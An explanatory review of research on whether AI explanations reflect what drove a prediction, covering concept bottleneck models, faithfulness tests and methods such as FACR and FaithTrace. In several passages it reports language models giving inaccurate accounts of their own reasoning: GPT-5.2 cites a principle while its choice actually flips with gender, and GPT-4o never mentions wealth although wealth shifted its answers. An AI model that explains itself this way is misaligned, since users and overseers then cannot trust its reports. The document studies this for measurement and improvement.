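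Earlier studies had found similar problems in bird models by using saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel influenced an output. Margeloiu and colleagues found that the value for wing pattern depended on the entire bird and the value for leg colour didn't depend on the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) adds that the models could predict a property of a body part, such as the length of the bill, when that part wasn't visible.

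These results may exaggerate the problem. In the bird data, every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, so recognising the species is enough to get every concept right. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) argues against generalising from such data without testing on datasets that label each image separately. Margeloiu and colleagues also acknowledge that saliency maps may not suit concept bottleneck models.

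Correlation between concepts affects which one an explanation names, even when every detector is accurate. Suppose "red head" and "red throat" always have the same value in the training photographs. Weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 then produce identical scores, and which weights the model ends up with may depend on the random starting point. The explanation from one trained model would be "because of the red head" and from another "because of the red throat". Both would be faithful, but a reader who concluded from the first that throats don't matter for identifying this bird would be relying on an arbitrary result of training.

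### When random concepts work almost as well

Many recent systems are post-hoc CBMs, which add a bottleneck to an already trained network. They keep the network's features fixed, compute concept values from them, and train a new classifier on those values. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts with random combinations of the features. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, classifiers using real concepts were only marginally more accurate than those using the same number of random combinations.

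Suppose a model has two features, a and b, and two "concepts" defined as p = a + b and q = a − b. Someone could name p "red head" and q "long bill". A classifier that needs a can recover it exactly, since a = (p + q) / 2. It will put a weight of 0.5 on each concept value, and a template will report that the red head and the long bill contributed to the score, even though the score depends only on a. With enough random combinations, the classifier can recover all the features this way, so the bottleneck no longer restricts which features it can use.

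The researchers checked the concepts directly on artificial images whose true concepts are known. The images show coloured, textured shapes in 36 classes. They compared the learned classifier with one that applied the correct rule for which concepts define each class. All figures are percentages.

| How the concept detectors were trained | Concept accuracy | Learned classifier | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
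| Task images, true labels | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Task images, a quarter of the labels randomly wrong | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| Visually different images, true labels | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The learned classifier was almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy can't be used to judge the concepts. Random labelling errors did little damage because they cancel out in training, but systematic errors don't cancel out. For example, if a labelling model marks a boat as present wherever there is water, the detector learns to respond to water, and "boat" in the explanation actually means water.

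The last row uses the method of Srivastava and colleagues. Its result is probably worse than it would be for birds, because Grounding DINO, an object detector trained on natural images, often failed to detect these artificial shapes. The concept accuracy of 85% also overstates how well the detector works, since most concepts are absent from any one image and a detector that rarely finds anything can still score well.

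In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) found related problems in methods that extract concepts from a trained network without replacing its classifier. These methods give each concept a value and an importance. Kumar and Ahuja multiplied the two, added up the results for each class, and compared the totals with the network's scores. They tested seven methods and judged none faithful. The best one on an object recognition task picked the same top class as the network for 99.2% of images, but on average it placed 19.5% of the probability on different classes than the network did. A sentence based on this method might name the network's top class but wrongly explain why the second class scored lower.

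### The pull of the typical description

A language model that receives the label may describe a typical member of the class instead of reporting the concept values. Hendricks and colleagues' generator did this with the mislabelled cliff swallow, but it learned from bird descriptions, so the result may not fully apply to a modern language model with explicit concept values in its prompt.

A language model is most likely to misreport a concept value when the value contradicts the label, which is also when an accurate sentence would be most useful. The sheep template printed that a pain-free animal had a severely tense muzzle, and the contradiction exposed the misnamed detector. A language model given the same values and the label "no pain" might well write that the muzzle looks relaxed. That sentence would be true of the sheep and would read better, but it would hide the fault. An instruction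 to assume the label is correct, like the one in MedCBR's prompt, makes this kind of error more likely.

Language models can also give a respectable reason instead of the real one when they explain their own choices. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that such explanations help to predict a model's behaviour on average. But about 7% of the explanations from leading models, and about 15% from two small ones, led every model that used them to the wrong prediction. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between doing nothing, which would let four men die, and acting, which would cause the deaths of four women. It chose to do nothing and said that its principle was not to take active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to act.

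## How can one measure whether a sentence matches what drove the prediction?

The easiest way to score an explanation is to count the words it shares with one that a person wrote for the same input, but this can favor an inaccurate explanation. If a birdwatcher wrote "It has a red head and black-and-white wings", the woodpecker sentence about the tree trunk would score higher than the accurate one about the missing rosy breast. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) points out that comparison with human annotations suits explanations that highlight parts of the input, but may not suit free text, which has no ground-truth explanation.

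Like CLIP-Score, ratings by people or judge models usually don't use the classifier. They are based only on the input, the label and the sentence.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that people can't currently judge whether a language model's explanations are faithful, because they would need to know how billions of parameters combine to produce an answer. A judge who has the concept contributions can check a sentence against them, but the check is only as accurate as those contributions.

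A test of faithfulness therefore needs evidence about the model itself. Most tests get it by changing the input and observing both the prediction and the explanation.

### Causal concept faithfulness

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) test language models that answer multiple-choice questions and explain their answers. Here the concepts are facts in the question, such as a person's age. An auxiliary model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts and rewrites the question with one of them changed or removed. The tested model then answers each version 50 times.

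The causal effect of a concept is how far the distribution of answers moves when the concept changes, averaged over the new values c′:

effect = average over c′ of D(answers with c′ ‖ original answers)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y) / Q(y)). It is zero if the answers keep the same probabilities. If a change moves the probabilities from 90% and 10% to 50% and 50%, D is 0.51.

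The citation rate is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence on the answer, counting explanations for both the original and changed questions. GPT-4o also judges whether each explanation does this. Causal concept faithfulness is the correlation between effects and citation rates across the concepts in a question. It is 1 if citation rates rise exactly in line with effects, and negative if concepts with smaller effects tend to be cited more often.

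In one question, a rich man and a low-income man have signed up to help with a library bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man double-checks the oven temperature. The model has to say who is "generally incompetent" and may answer "undetermined". GPT-4o had these results:

| Concept | Effect | Citation rate |
|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
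| The activity they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The mean effect is 0.233 and the mean citation rate is 0.333. Multiplying each concept's two deviations from these means and adding the products gives −0.203. Dividing this by the square root of each set's summed squared deviations, 0.498 for the effects and 0.816 for the citation rates, gives a correlation of −0.50. The published score is −0.34 instead because Matton and colleagues estimate all the questions together with a hierarchical Bayesian model, so each question's estimate also draws on data from the others. The 90% interval runs from −0.92 to 0.28, so the sign is uncertain.

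Changing the questions showed what the explanations left out. GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and said that the men's actions were ambiguous. When the information about wealth was removed, it often chose the man asking for help. The ambiguity was the same in both versions, so it can't have been the whole reason. Matton and colleagues suspect the cause is safety training, which teaches models to avoid potentially harmful answers about social groups.

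Scores for whole datasets are more reliable than scores for single questions. The table gives them with 90% intervals.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

Each column is based on 30 questions, and the intervals overlap too much to rank the models. A higher score also doesn't mean the failures are less harmful. GPT-3.5 scored highest on the social bias questions, but its explanations hid social bias more often than GPT-4o's did.

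The list of effects is often more informative than the score. For a medical question about a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, her mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude never cited it in its explanations. It always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. A doctor could use that information without knowing the correlation.

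The correlation also does not account for scale. If GPT-4o had cited wealth in one explanation out of ten and never cited the other two concepts, its score would have been a perfect 1. The method relies heavily on GPT-4o, which writes the edits, judges the explanations and is one of the models under test. Matton and colleagues found that GPT-4o generally did this work well but made some errors, and they acknowledge that their method can mishandle correlated concepts. All three models are now old, and the scores for newer models come from other tests.

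### Inserting a word or editing the picture

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the word-insertion test that several of the training methods used. In one example from e-SNLI, a model compared a description of a musician in a black suit with "A tall person in a suit" and answered "neutral". When the researchers inserted "blue" before "suit", the answer changed to "contradiction", but the model's explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention "blue".

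They applied the test to three datasets and four kinds of explanation model, all built on the language model T5. When an insertion changed the label, between 49% and 88% of the explanations didn't mention it. T5 is a small, old model, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

The test can catch an omission that a reader would probably not suspect. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, inserted "greyish" before "building" in a description of an older man sweeping the ground. Before the insertion, Qwen2.5-72B gave a 99.8% probability that the text did not settle whether the man was outdoors. Afterward, it gave a 93.8% probability that he was outdoors, but its explanation mentioned only the sweeping.

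But the test covers only the inserted words, so it can miss a shortcut already in the input. An insertion might also work indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to other words. Atanasova and colleagues expect this to be rare but did not check. Their second test builds a new input from the reasons in the explanation and checks that the label stays the same. By this test, up to 40% of explanations on ComVE were unfaithful, but it needs rules written for each dataset.

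The self-critique experiments showed that an explanation can pass the insertion test by repeating the whole input. Siegel and colleagues therefore also count insertions that had no effect. Their score, phi-CCT, is the correlation between whether an insertion changed the label and whether the explanation mentions it, so a model that always repeats its input gets no credit. Suppose 10 of 100 insertions change the label, and the explanations mention 8 of these 10 and 9 of the other 90. The insertion test gives 80%, but phi-CCT is 0.56 because more than half of the insertions mentioned had no effect on the label.

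This score has its own bias. Random words seldom change a label (only 1.4% did for Qwen2.5-72B on ComVE), so unnecessary mentions dominate the result and short explanations look more faithful. Siegel and colleagues corrected for this with another score that combines results from prompts for shorter and longer explanations. Across 75 models, the larger ones in each family were more faithful on every score. Small models can do very badly. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) found a phi-CCT near zero for Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B before any special training.

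*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of image predictions by editing the feature that the explanation names. In one example, a vision-language model recognised a racket, and its explanation cited the strings. After an image editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model still answered "racket" and its explanation still cited the strings.

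A model can pass without changing its answer. If someone removes the headlights from a photograph of a car, the wheels and windshield are still enough to identify the car, but the new explanation must no longer cite the headlights. A judge model decides whether both the answer and the explanation fit the edited image. On 300 image-question pairs, models passed between 44% (Gemma3-27B) and 60% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of the edits. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, Gemini's pass rate fell to 54%.

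Failing this test is more informative than passing it, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge. A model that never used the headlights can pass by detecting that they are gone. The test also starts from the factors in the explanation, so it can't find any that the explanation omits. And the check on the edits allows up to 30% of the pixels outside the target area to change, so the answer could change for some other reason.

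### Comparing what the answer and the explanation depend on

Parcalabescu and Frank avoid editing by comparing which parts of the input influence the answer and which influence the explanation. They use Shapley values, which measure a token's contribution by adding it to many different subsets of the other tokens and averaging the change in the output. They divide each value by the sum of the absolute values, and average the results over all the words of the output. Their score, CC-SHAP, is the cosine similarity between the two lists:

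CC-SHAP = (a · e) / (|a| × |e|)

Here a holds the contributions to the answer and e those to the explanation. Suppose the head, breast and wings of a woodpecker contribute 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the label but 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 to the sentence. The score is 0.18 / 0.54, or 0.33, which suggests that the label and the sentence have different sources.

CC-SHAP can detect this without an editor or a judge, but it doesn't check what the sentence means. "Because the head is not red" could depend on the same parts of the photograph as "because the head is red" and get the same score. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that their score, like earlier tests, measures self-consistency, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The earlier tests also disagree with each other. On e-SNLI, LLaMA 2-7B passed between 1% and 65% of the time, depending on the test.

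Their follow-up, *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024), applies CC-SHAP to three vision-language models, which were less self-consistent than text-only models. The image mattered more to the explanations than to the answers. In one example, a model said a picture contained no people, and its explanation described a long bench with orange stripes. An explanation can therefore contain many correct visual details even if the model made little use of the image to answer.

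Even inside the network, a large overlap in active concepts doesn't show that the shared concepts drive the answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used sparse autoencoders to find the internal concepts active when a language model answered directly and when it answered after written reasoning. They then removed the shared concepts and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Overlap barely predicted this drop. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median drop 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some shared concepts that strongly affected the answer never appeared in the written reasoning.

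### Predicting what the model will do next

If an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests this with records from seven datasets on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. A model classifies one record and explains its answer. Five other models then predict its answer for a second record that differs in at most two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

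gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6/20, or 30%.

The study covers 7,000 pairs of records and 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend with size.

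An explanation can help an observer without being complete, so these results don't necessarily contradict the failures that Matton and colleagues found. "Because of the red head and the black-and-white wings" omits the second-largest contribution to the woodpecker prediction, yet an observer who reads it will correctly expect a different label for many birds without red heads. The gain also leaves most of the wrong predictions uncorrected, and because it is an average, it can coexist with the minority of explanations that misled every predictor.

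The gain also varied by topic and was only 6.0% on moral dilemmas, compared with 42.8% on diabetes records. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes this as consistent with the earlier finding that models are less faithful on ethical issues. But all three models that Matton and colleagues tested scored higher on social bias than on medicine, so the difference between topics may depend on the test.

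A more direct test of faithfulness replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were better in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the best Qwen 3 models, the gain was 34.2% with their own explanations and 31.2% with the substitutes. The consistent advantage is good evidence that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. But other models' explanations produced about nine tenths of the gain, perhaps because different models use similar criteria. Most of the gain therefore shows only that the explanations are sensible, not that they report what happened inside the model.

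Some of the remaining errors come from chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticises faithfulness tests for overlooking that language models can answer the same question differently from run to run. No explanation could make such a model fully predictable. For Qwen3-32B, the measured gain was 35.6%, while an ideal predictor would reach 77.8%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

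### Checking the tests

Researchers rarely know a language model's reasons for an answer, which makes it hard to tell whether a test of faithfulness works. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, got around this by editing facts stored in models. For example, they might edit one copy of a model to treat the singer Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies answer "no" to "Is Rihanna a singer?", but for different reasons. For the first copy, a good test should score the explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" above "Rihanna is a lawyer".

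Across two models and four tasks, CC-SHAP rated the right explanation higher between 34.5% and 89.8% of the time, where chance is 50%. A test based on predicting the model's answer never exceeded 7.7%, and a word-insertion test scored zero in every case. These low scores understate how well the two tests work, because both give coarse results and the scoring counts a tie as a failure. The word-insertion test probably gave both explanations the same result, since neither would contain a randomly chosen adjective.

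Still, a test that can't separate two explanations is no use for judging a single sentence, even if its average over thousands is informative. Zaman and Srivastava found that tests did better when they measured changes in probability instead of in the final answer. Their benchmark also has a weakness, because some of the edits may not have worked. On the analogy task, the edited models gave the supposedly faithful explanation the higher probability less than half the time.

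### Setting the concept values directly

Testing is much simpler when the label depends only on concept values. Nobody has to rewrite the input or estimate an effect from samples, because a program can change one value and compute the new scores exactly. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record the concept values, class scores, label and sentence.
2. Set one concept value to a reference level and recompute the scores and label.
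3. Generate the sentence again from the changed values and the new label.
4. Compare the change in the scores with the change in the sentence, then restore the value and repeat for the next concept.

For the woodpecker, a natural reference level is zero, the average over the training images. The test also needs a runner-up. Suppose it is the downy woodpecker, with weights of 0 for a red head, 1.4 for black-and-white wings and −0.6 for a rosy breast.

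| Value set to zero | Red-headed woodpecker | Downy woodpecker | Lead | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.1 | 2.3 | 1.8 | red-headed |
| red head | 1.7 | 2.3 | −0.6 | downy |
| rosy breast | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.5 | red-headed |
| black-and-white wings | 3.6 | 0.9 | 2.7 | red-headed |

Without the red head, the label changes to downy woodpecker, so the new sentence should name that species and stop giving a red head as a reason. A language model might instead mention the small red patch on the head of a male downy woodpecker, because people often describe the species that way. The test would count this as an error, since the value for a red head is now only average and has no weight for the new label.

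Removing the rosy breast value lowers the score by 1.2 but does not change the label. An accurate template then drops its clause about the breast. The sentence about the red head, wings and tree trunk never mentioned the breast, so it would probably stay the same and fail the test. Comparing only labels would miss this omission. The mention of the tree trunk fails even without an intervention, because the classifier has no value for it.

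The tester must decide whether the sentence is supposed to explain the class score or the choice between two species. The black-and-white wings add 0.5 to the score for the red-headed woodpecker, but removing them widens its lead over the downy woodpecker from 1.8 to 2.7, because they are stronger evidence for the downy woodpecker. "Because of the black-and-white wings" is therefore correct about the red-headed woodpecker's score but wrong as a reason for choosing it over the downy woodpecker.

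The sentence should also stay the same when a value that doesn't affect the prediction changes. Suppose the model gives "long bill" a weight of zero for both species. If the sentence mentions the bill but stops mentioning it when that value changes, it was presenting an irrelevant feature as a reason. MedCBR would fail in this way on every concept, because its diagnoses bypass the concept values. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) uses both requirements, sensitivity and invariance, in training, and other systems use influence scores to select the text.

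One can combine the results into a correlation like the one Matton and colleagues use. Suppose a language model writes ten sentences about the original photograph. All ten mention the head, nine mention the wings and one mentions the breast. The effects on the class score are 2.4 for the head, 0.5 for the wings and 1.2 for the breast, so the correlation is 0.25. But an accurate template mentions all three parts every time, which makes the correlation undefined because the number of mentions doesn't vary between parts. Comparing the effects with the sizes stated in the sentence is better. The template's 59%, 12% and 29% match the effects almost perfectly.

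The size of an effect depends on the reference level. Setting the red head to −1, for a head less red than average, lowers the score by 3.6 instead of 2.4. Changing one value at a time can also miss a cause if the bottleneck's final stage isn't linear. If either a red head or a red throat is enough for the label, removing only one has no effect, so the tester has to remove both at once.

The procedure also assumes that the concept names are accurate. The sheep explanation about an "extended V" muzzle would pass, because that value did raise the score for "no pain". Testing the names requires editing the photograph, for example by recolouring the woodpecker's head brown. The value for "red head" should then fall, and the values for the wings and breast should hardly change. If the label changes while every concept value stays the same, the classifier is using information that doesn't pass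 through the concepts.

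## Can a model be made to name only the factors that mattered?

A test that detects unfaithful explanations can also help produce better ones. If a classifier computes its label from concept values, training can penalise it when changing a value has the wrong effect, and the same values can control which words a verbalizer may use. If the classifier is already trained, a program can measure how each candidate phrase affects the class score and print only the most influential phrases. Neither an unconstrained verbalizer nor training on human explanations connects the words to the prediction in this way.

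### Training a classifier to use the right muscles

*Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* describes FACR, a system that recognises pain and emotions in photographs of faces. Its concepts are action units, which are individual muscle movements such as lowering the brow or raising the cheeks. An encoder gives each movement k a value zₖ between 0 and 1, and a classification layer computes the label from those values alone:

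z = encoder(x),  y = head(z)

FACR is therefore a concept bottleneck model. Its designers add a graph that lists which movements should affect each class and whether each one should raise or lower the class's score. For pain, the list comes from a published formula:

pain = brow lowering + max(cheek raising, lid tightening) + max(nose wrinkling, lip raising) + eye closing

During training, the program sets one zₖ to zero, recomputes the class score and records the drop, dₖ = (original score) − (score with zₖ = 0). Two losses compare these drops with the graph:

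sensitivity loss = average over listed movements of max(0, γ − sₖ × dₖ)

invariance loss = average over unlisted movements of dₖ²

Here sₖ is +1 if the movement should raise the score and −1 if it should lower it, and γ is the smallest drop that avoids a penalty. If γ is 1 and removing the lowered brow reduces the pain score by 0.6, the sensitivity penalty is 0.4. A movement that isn't on the list but has the same effect would have an invariance penalty of 0.36. The full training loss adds both penalties, each with an adjustable weight, to the usual losses for wrong labels and wrong movement values.

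As a side effect, the sensitivity loss can reward the model for detecting movements that aren't there. If a face doesn't show a listed movement, zₖ is already near zero, so setting it to zero changes almost nothing and the penalty stays close to γ. Training can reduce that penalty by raising zₖ, and only the loss for wrong movement values works against this.

The researchers tested FACR on 48,398 video frames of 25 people with shoulder pain, always on a person who was absent from training.

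| Measure | Without the two losses | With the two losses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the pain formula | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| Sensitivity | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Invariance | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Pain detection (AUROC) | 0.83 | 0.79 |

Agreement is the overlap between the movements the model uses for pain and the six in the formula. Sensitivity is the share of interventions on listed movements that changed the score in the right direction, and invariance is the share of interventions on unlisted movements that left it almost unchanged. With a smaller weight on the invariance loss, agreement reached 0.66 but invariance was only 0.32, so the model used the right movements but also reacted to many wrong ones.

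The researchers acknowledge that training and testing used the same list of movements. The result therefore shows that the trained behaviour carries over to new people, but not that FACR discovered which movements matter. The list is a good one, since the dataset labels a frame as painful whenever the formula gives more than zero.

The agreement of 0.08 means that the model trained without the two losses relied mostly on movements outside the formula, not that its explanations were unfaithful. That model also computes its label from movement values, and it detected pain slightly better than the model trained with the losses. A faithful sentence about it would name the movements it relied on, while a sentence that named the six in the formula would be plausible but wrong. The losses changed the classifier so that its reasons matched an accepted list. A hospital may well prefer such a classifier,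 but training one is a different task from describing whatever factors a given classifier uses.

### When the list is wrong

For emotions, the researchers learned the graph from data in which another AI model, GPT-4V, had labelled the movements. They then tested FACR on seven classes of expression in a separate video collection. The losses raised agreement with the graph from 0.50 to 0.84.

They also trained a model on a scrambled graph, in which each emotion had another emotion's list of movements. The model's agreement was 0.71 with the scrambled graph and 0.44 with the original. The researchers correctly take this as evidence that the graph affects the system's behavior. It also means that training with these losses will fit a classifier to a wrong account of emotion about as readily as to a right one.

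A stricter measure is the share of invoked movements that are present in the face. With the learned graph, this share was 0.24, no better than the 0.27 for a model without the losses. It rose to 0.59 with a verified graph, built from standard descriptions of each emotion. But the matching control for the verified graph scored 0.50, so much of the improvement seems to come from the better list rather than the losses. Recognition was poor throughout, with an average F1 score of about 0.21 over the seven classes.

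### A gate on the words

FACR's sentences come from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model with one special token for each movement. Before the model chooses its next word, the system adjusts the score of each movement's token:

adjustment for movement k = β × min(zₖ − ½, 0)

Suppose β is 20. A movement with a value of 0.1 gets an adjustment of −8, which multiplies the odds of its word coming next by about 0.0003. A movement with a value of 0.6 or 0.95 gets no adjustment. The gate can therefore only suppress words. The system also inserts the predicted emotion into the sentence instead of letting the language model choose it.

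Without the gate, setting a movement's value to zero removed that movement from the sentence only 6% of the time. The language model had learned which movements usually occur together and with which emotion, and it wrote those. With the gate, setting a listed movement's value to zero removed the word 62% of the time. The researchers attribute the remaining failures to sentences that hadn't named the movement in the first place, which left nothing to remove. In some of those cases the face may not have shown the movement, but in others the sentence left out a movement that was on the list. Another language model, Gemma 3 1B, more often wrote no explanation at all, which no gate of this kind can prevent.

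After an intervention on an irrelevant movement, the sentence still listed the same movements 64% of the time. In the other cases, the wording changed even though that movement should not have affected the prediction. The gate treats each movement separately, but the language model's prompt contains all the values, so changing one can affect what the model writes about another.

The researchers describe the gated explanations as "faithful by construction". The gate nearly guarantees that a named movement is active, meaning that its value isn't far below one half, but it doesn't check whether the movement affected the label. The paper's example of a typical explanation lists a dropped jaw, raised lip corners and pressed lips as "characteristic of happiness". The standard description of happiness includes only raised cheeks and raised lip corners. If the classifier follows that description,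 the dropped jaw and pressed lips had little effect on the prediction, and the sentence omits raised cheeks, which should have had an effect.

A gate based on the effect dₖ instead of the value zₖ would come closer to naming only the factors that mattered, and training already computes dₖ. In the woodpecker example, this gate would let the sentence mention the missing rosy breast, which a gate on concept values, like ExAID's thresholds, would suppress.

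The language model's contribution here is also unclear. A template that lists every movement with a value above one half would drop a movement whenever someone set its value to zero, and would never change for any other reason. The researchers instead made a comparison with an ordinary language model, giving it the active movements as text and asking it for the emotion. Although this model had no special training, its answers changed in line with the graph for 57% of the listed movements and stayed the same for 72% of the irrelevant ones. The researchers concede that such consistency doesn't require FACR's mechanism. They argue for FACR because it covers the whole path from photograph to sentence and provides values to intervene on, but the same argument supports concept bottleneck models in general.

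### Matching a finished network to phrases

FACR has to train the classifier. Many networks in use have no concept values, and their owners may not want to retrain them. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, found a simple way to compare the features of such a network with text. CLIP encodes images and texts in a shared space, so that a photograph of a dog lies close to the word "dog". The researchers learned a map from the network's features z to CLIP's features for the same photograph:

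h(z) = Wz + b

Moayeri and colleagues chose W and b to minimise the average squared distance between h(z) and CLIP's encoding of the same image on ImageNet photographs, and left the network unchanged. The similarity between an image and a phrase is the cosine of the angle between h(z) and t, CLIP's encoding of the phrase. They used an affine map because a more flexible one might change what the features mean.

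Using Text-To-Concept with 28 phrases as concepts, a new linear classifier identified ten kinds of object with 93.8% accuracy. But a phrase can match the features of an image without affecting the original network's label. In one example, a network labelled a photograph "cat" and the best-matching phrase was "cushions".

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) used that photograph to introduce TEXTER, which isolates the important features before looking for a phrase. It scores each feature with integrated gradients, a method that adds up how the class score responds as the features grow from zero to their actual values. If the last layer is linear, the result is the feature's value times its weight, as in a concept contribution. TEXTER takes the six features with the highest scores, generates an artificial image that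 activates them strongly, and compares that image with 130 candidate phrases. A language model writes 100 of the phrases from the class name alone, and a vision-language model writes the other 30 from the photograph and the class name. For the cat, TEXTER chose "whisker spots".

A phrase that describes the artificial images is useful only if they contain what the network responded to, so the images need checking. ResNet-18 gave 92% of them the original label, but a vision transformer gave only 11% the original label. Yamauchi and colleagues therefore added a sparse autoencoder to separate the features first. This raised the transformer's figure to 99% but lowered that of a version of ResNet-50 from 79% to 48%.

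The main evaluation in the TEXTER paper compared each method's phrases with TEXTER's own artificial images, which favours TEXTER. Text-To-Concept scored higher when the original photographs were used instead. The paper acknowledges that neither comparison measures what caused the prediction. In another test, hiding or revealing the parts of the photograph that each phrase refers to affected the class score somewhat more for TEXTER's phrases. However, hiding a cat's body also hides its stripes, so this test can't determine which of the two mattered.

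### Choosing phrases by their effect

In their next method, FaithTrace, the same researchers dropped the artificial image and calculated the effect of each phrase on the class score. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, start from the similarity s between the mapped features and a phrase, and ask which small change to the features would increase it fastest. The answer is the gradient of s:

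v = Wᵀ(t̂ − s × ĥ) / |h(z)|

The hats mark vectors scaled to length 1. After scaling v to length 1 as well, FaithTrace computes how fast the score of class c would change if the features moved in that direction:

influence of the phrase = ∇(score of c) · v̂

This is a directional derivative, like the one ExAID uses, but its direction comes from a phrase instead of example images. FaithTrace ranks the 130 candidates by influence and prints the highest-ranked ones.

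An invented example shows how this differs from matching. Suppose the network has two features and the map leaves them unchanged. The photograph has features (0.6, 0.8), "red head" is (1, 0) and "tree trunk" is (0, 1). The weights for "woodpecker" are 2 and 1.

| Phrase | Similarity | Direction v̂ | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| red head | 0.6 | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 |
| tree trunk | 0.8 | (−0.8, 0.6) | −1.6 + 0.6 = −1.0 |

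Text-To-Concept would choose "tree trunk" and FaithTrace would choose "red head". Real examples show a similar difference. For a photograph of a brambling, a small finch, the two earlier methods produced phrases such as "birdseed" and "feeding on ground", while FaithTrace produced "orange mottled plumage".

### Is the improvement real?

Yamauchi and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often the top-ranked phrase had a negative influence, meaning it lowered the class score. All figures are percentages.

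| Network | Random phrase | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER | FaithTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.0 | 43.8 | 30.9 | 3.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 85.5 | 39.0 | 25.4 | 3.6 |
| ViT | 62.1 | 42.1 | 27.4 | 0.7 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 78.7 | 48.7 | 62.5 | 4.2 |

FaithTrace selects phrases by the same quantity that the table reports, so it could hardly have lost this comparison. Its top phrase has a negative influence only if all 130 candidates do. The 3.7% therefore means that the list contained no phrase with a positive influence for 37 photographs. Yamauchi and colleagues also attribute the remaining failures to the limited set of candidates. The columns for the older methods are more informative, since those methods did not select by influence. These columns suggest that how closely a phrase matches the image is a poor guide to whether it raises the class score.

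In the random column, a phrase lowered the predicted class's score 83% of the time on ResNet-18, even though the candidates are supposed to describe that class. Irrelevant phrases should lower it only about half the time. The likely reason is that the formula for v subtracts a multiple of ĥ, so moving towards almost any phrase also means moving away from the features the photograph already has, which produced its label. In the invented example, the trunk feature has a positive weight and supplied 0.8 of the woodpecker's score of 2.0, but its influence is −1.0 because more trunk comes with less red. A negative influence therefore doesn't show that something counted against the prediction.

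A positive influence has a similar problem. The derivative measures how the score would change if the image matched the phrase more closely, not how much the phrase's content contributed to the score. For the young red-headed woodpecker whose head is still brown, "red head" could rank first because adding red would raise the score, even though no red head contributed to the prediction. Most candidate phrases come from the class name alone, so the list will often include features that the image lacks.

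This makes one example hard to interpret. A network mistook a jay for a little blue heron, and FaithTrace's explanation was "wetland habitat". Yamauchi and colleagues point out that most training photographs of this heron show wetlands, and conclude that the network relied on the background. They may be right, but a method that described the typical heron rather than this photograph could produce the same explanation. Replacing the background and running the network again would help show whether the background caused the error.

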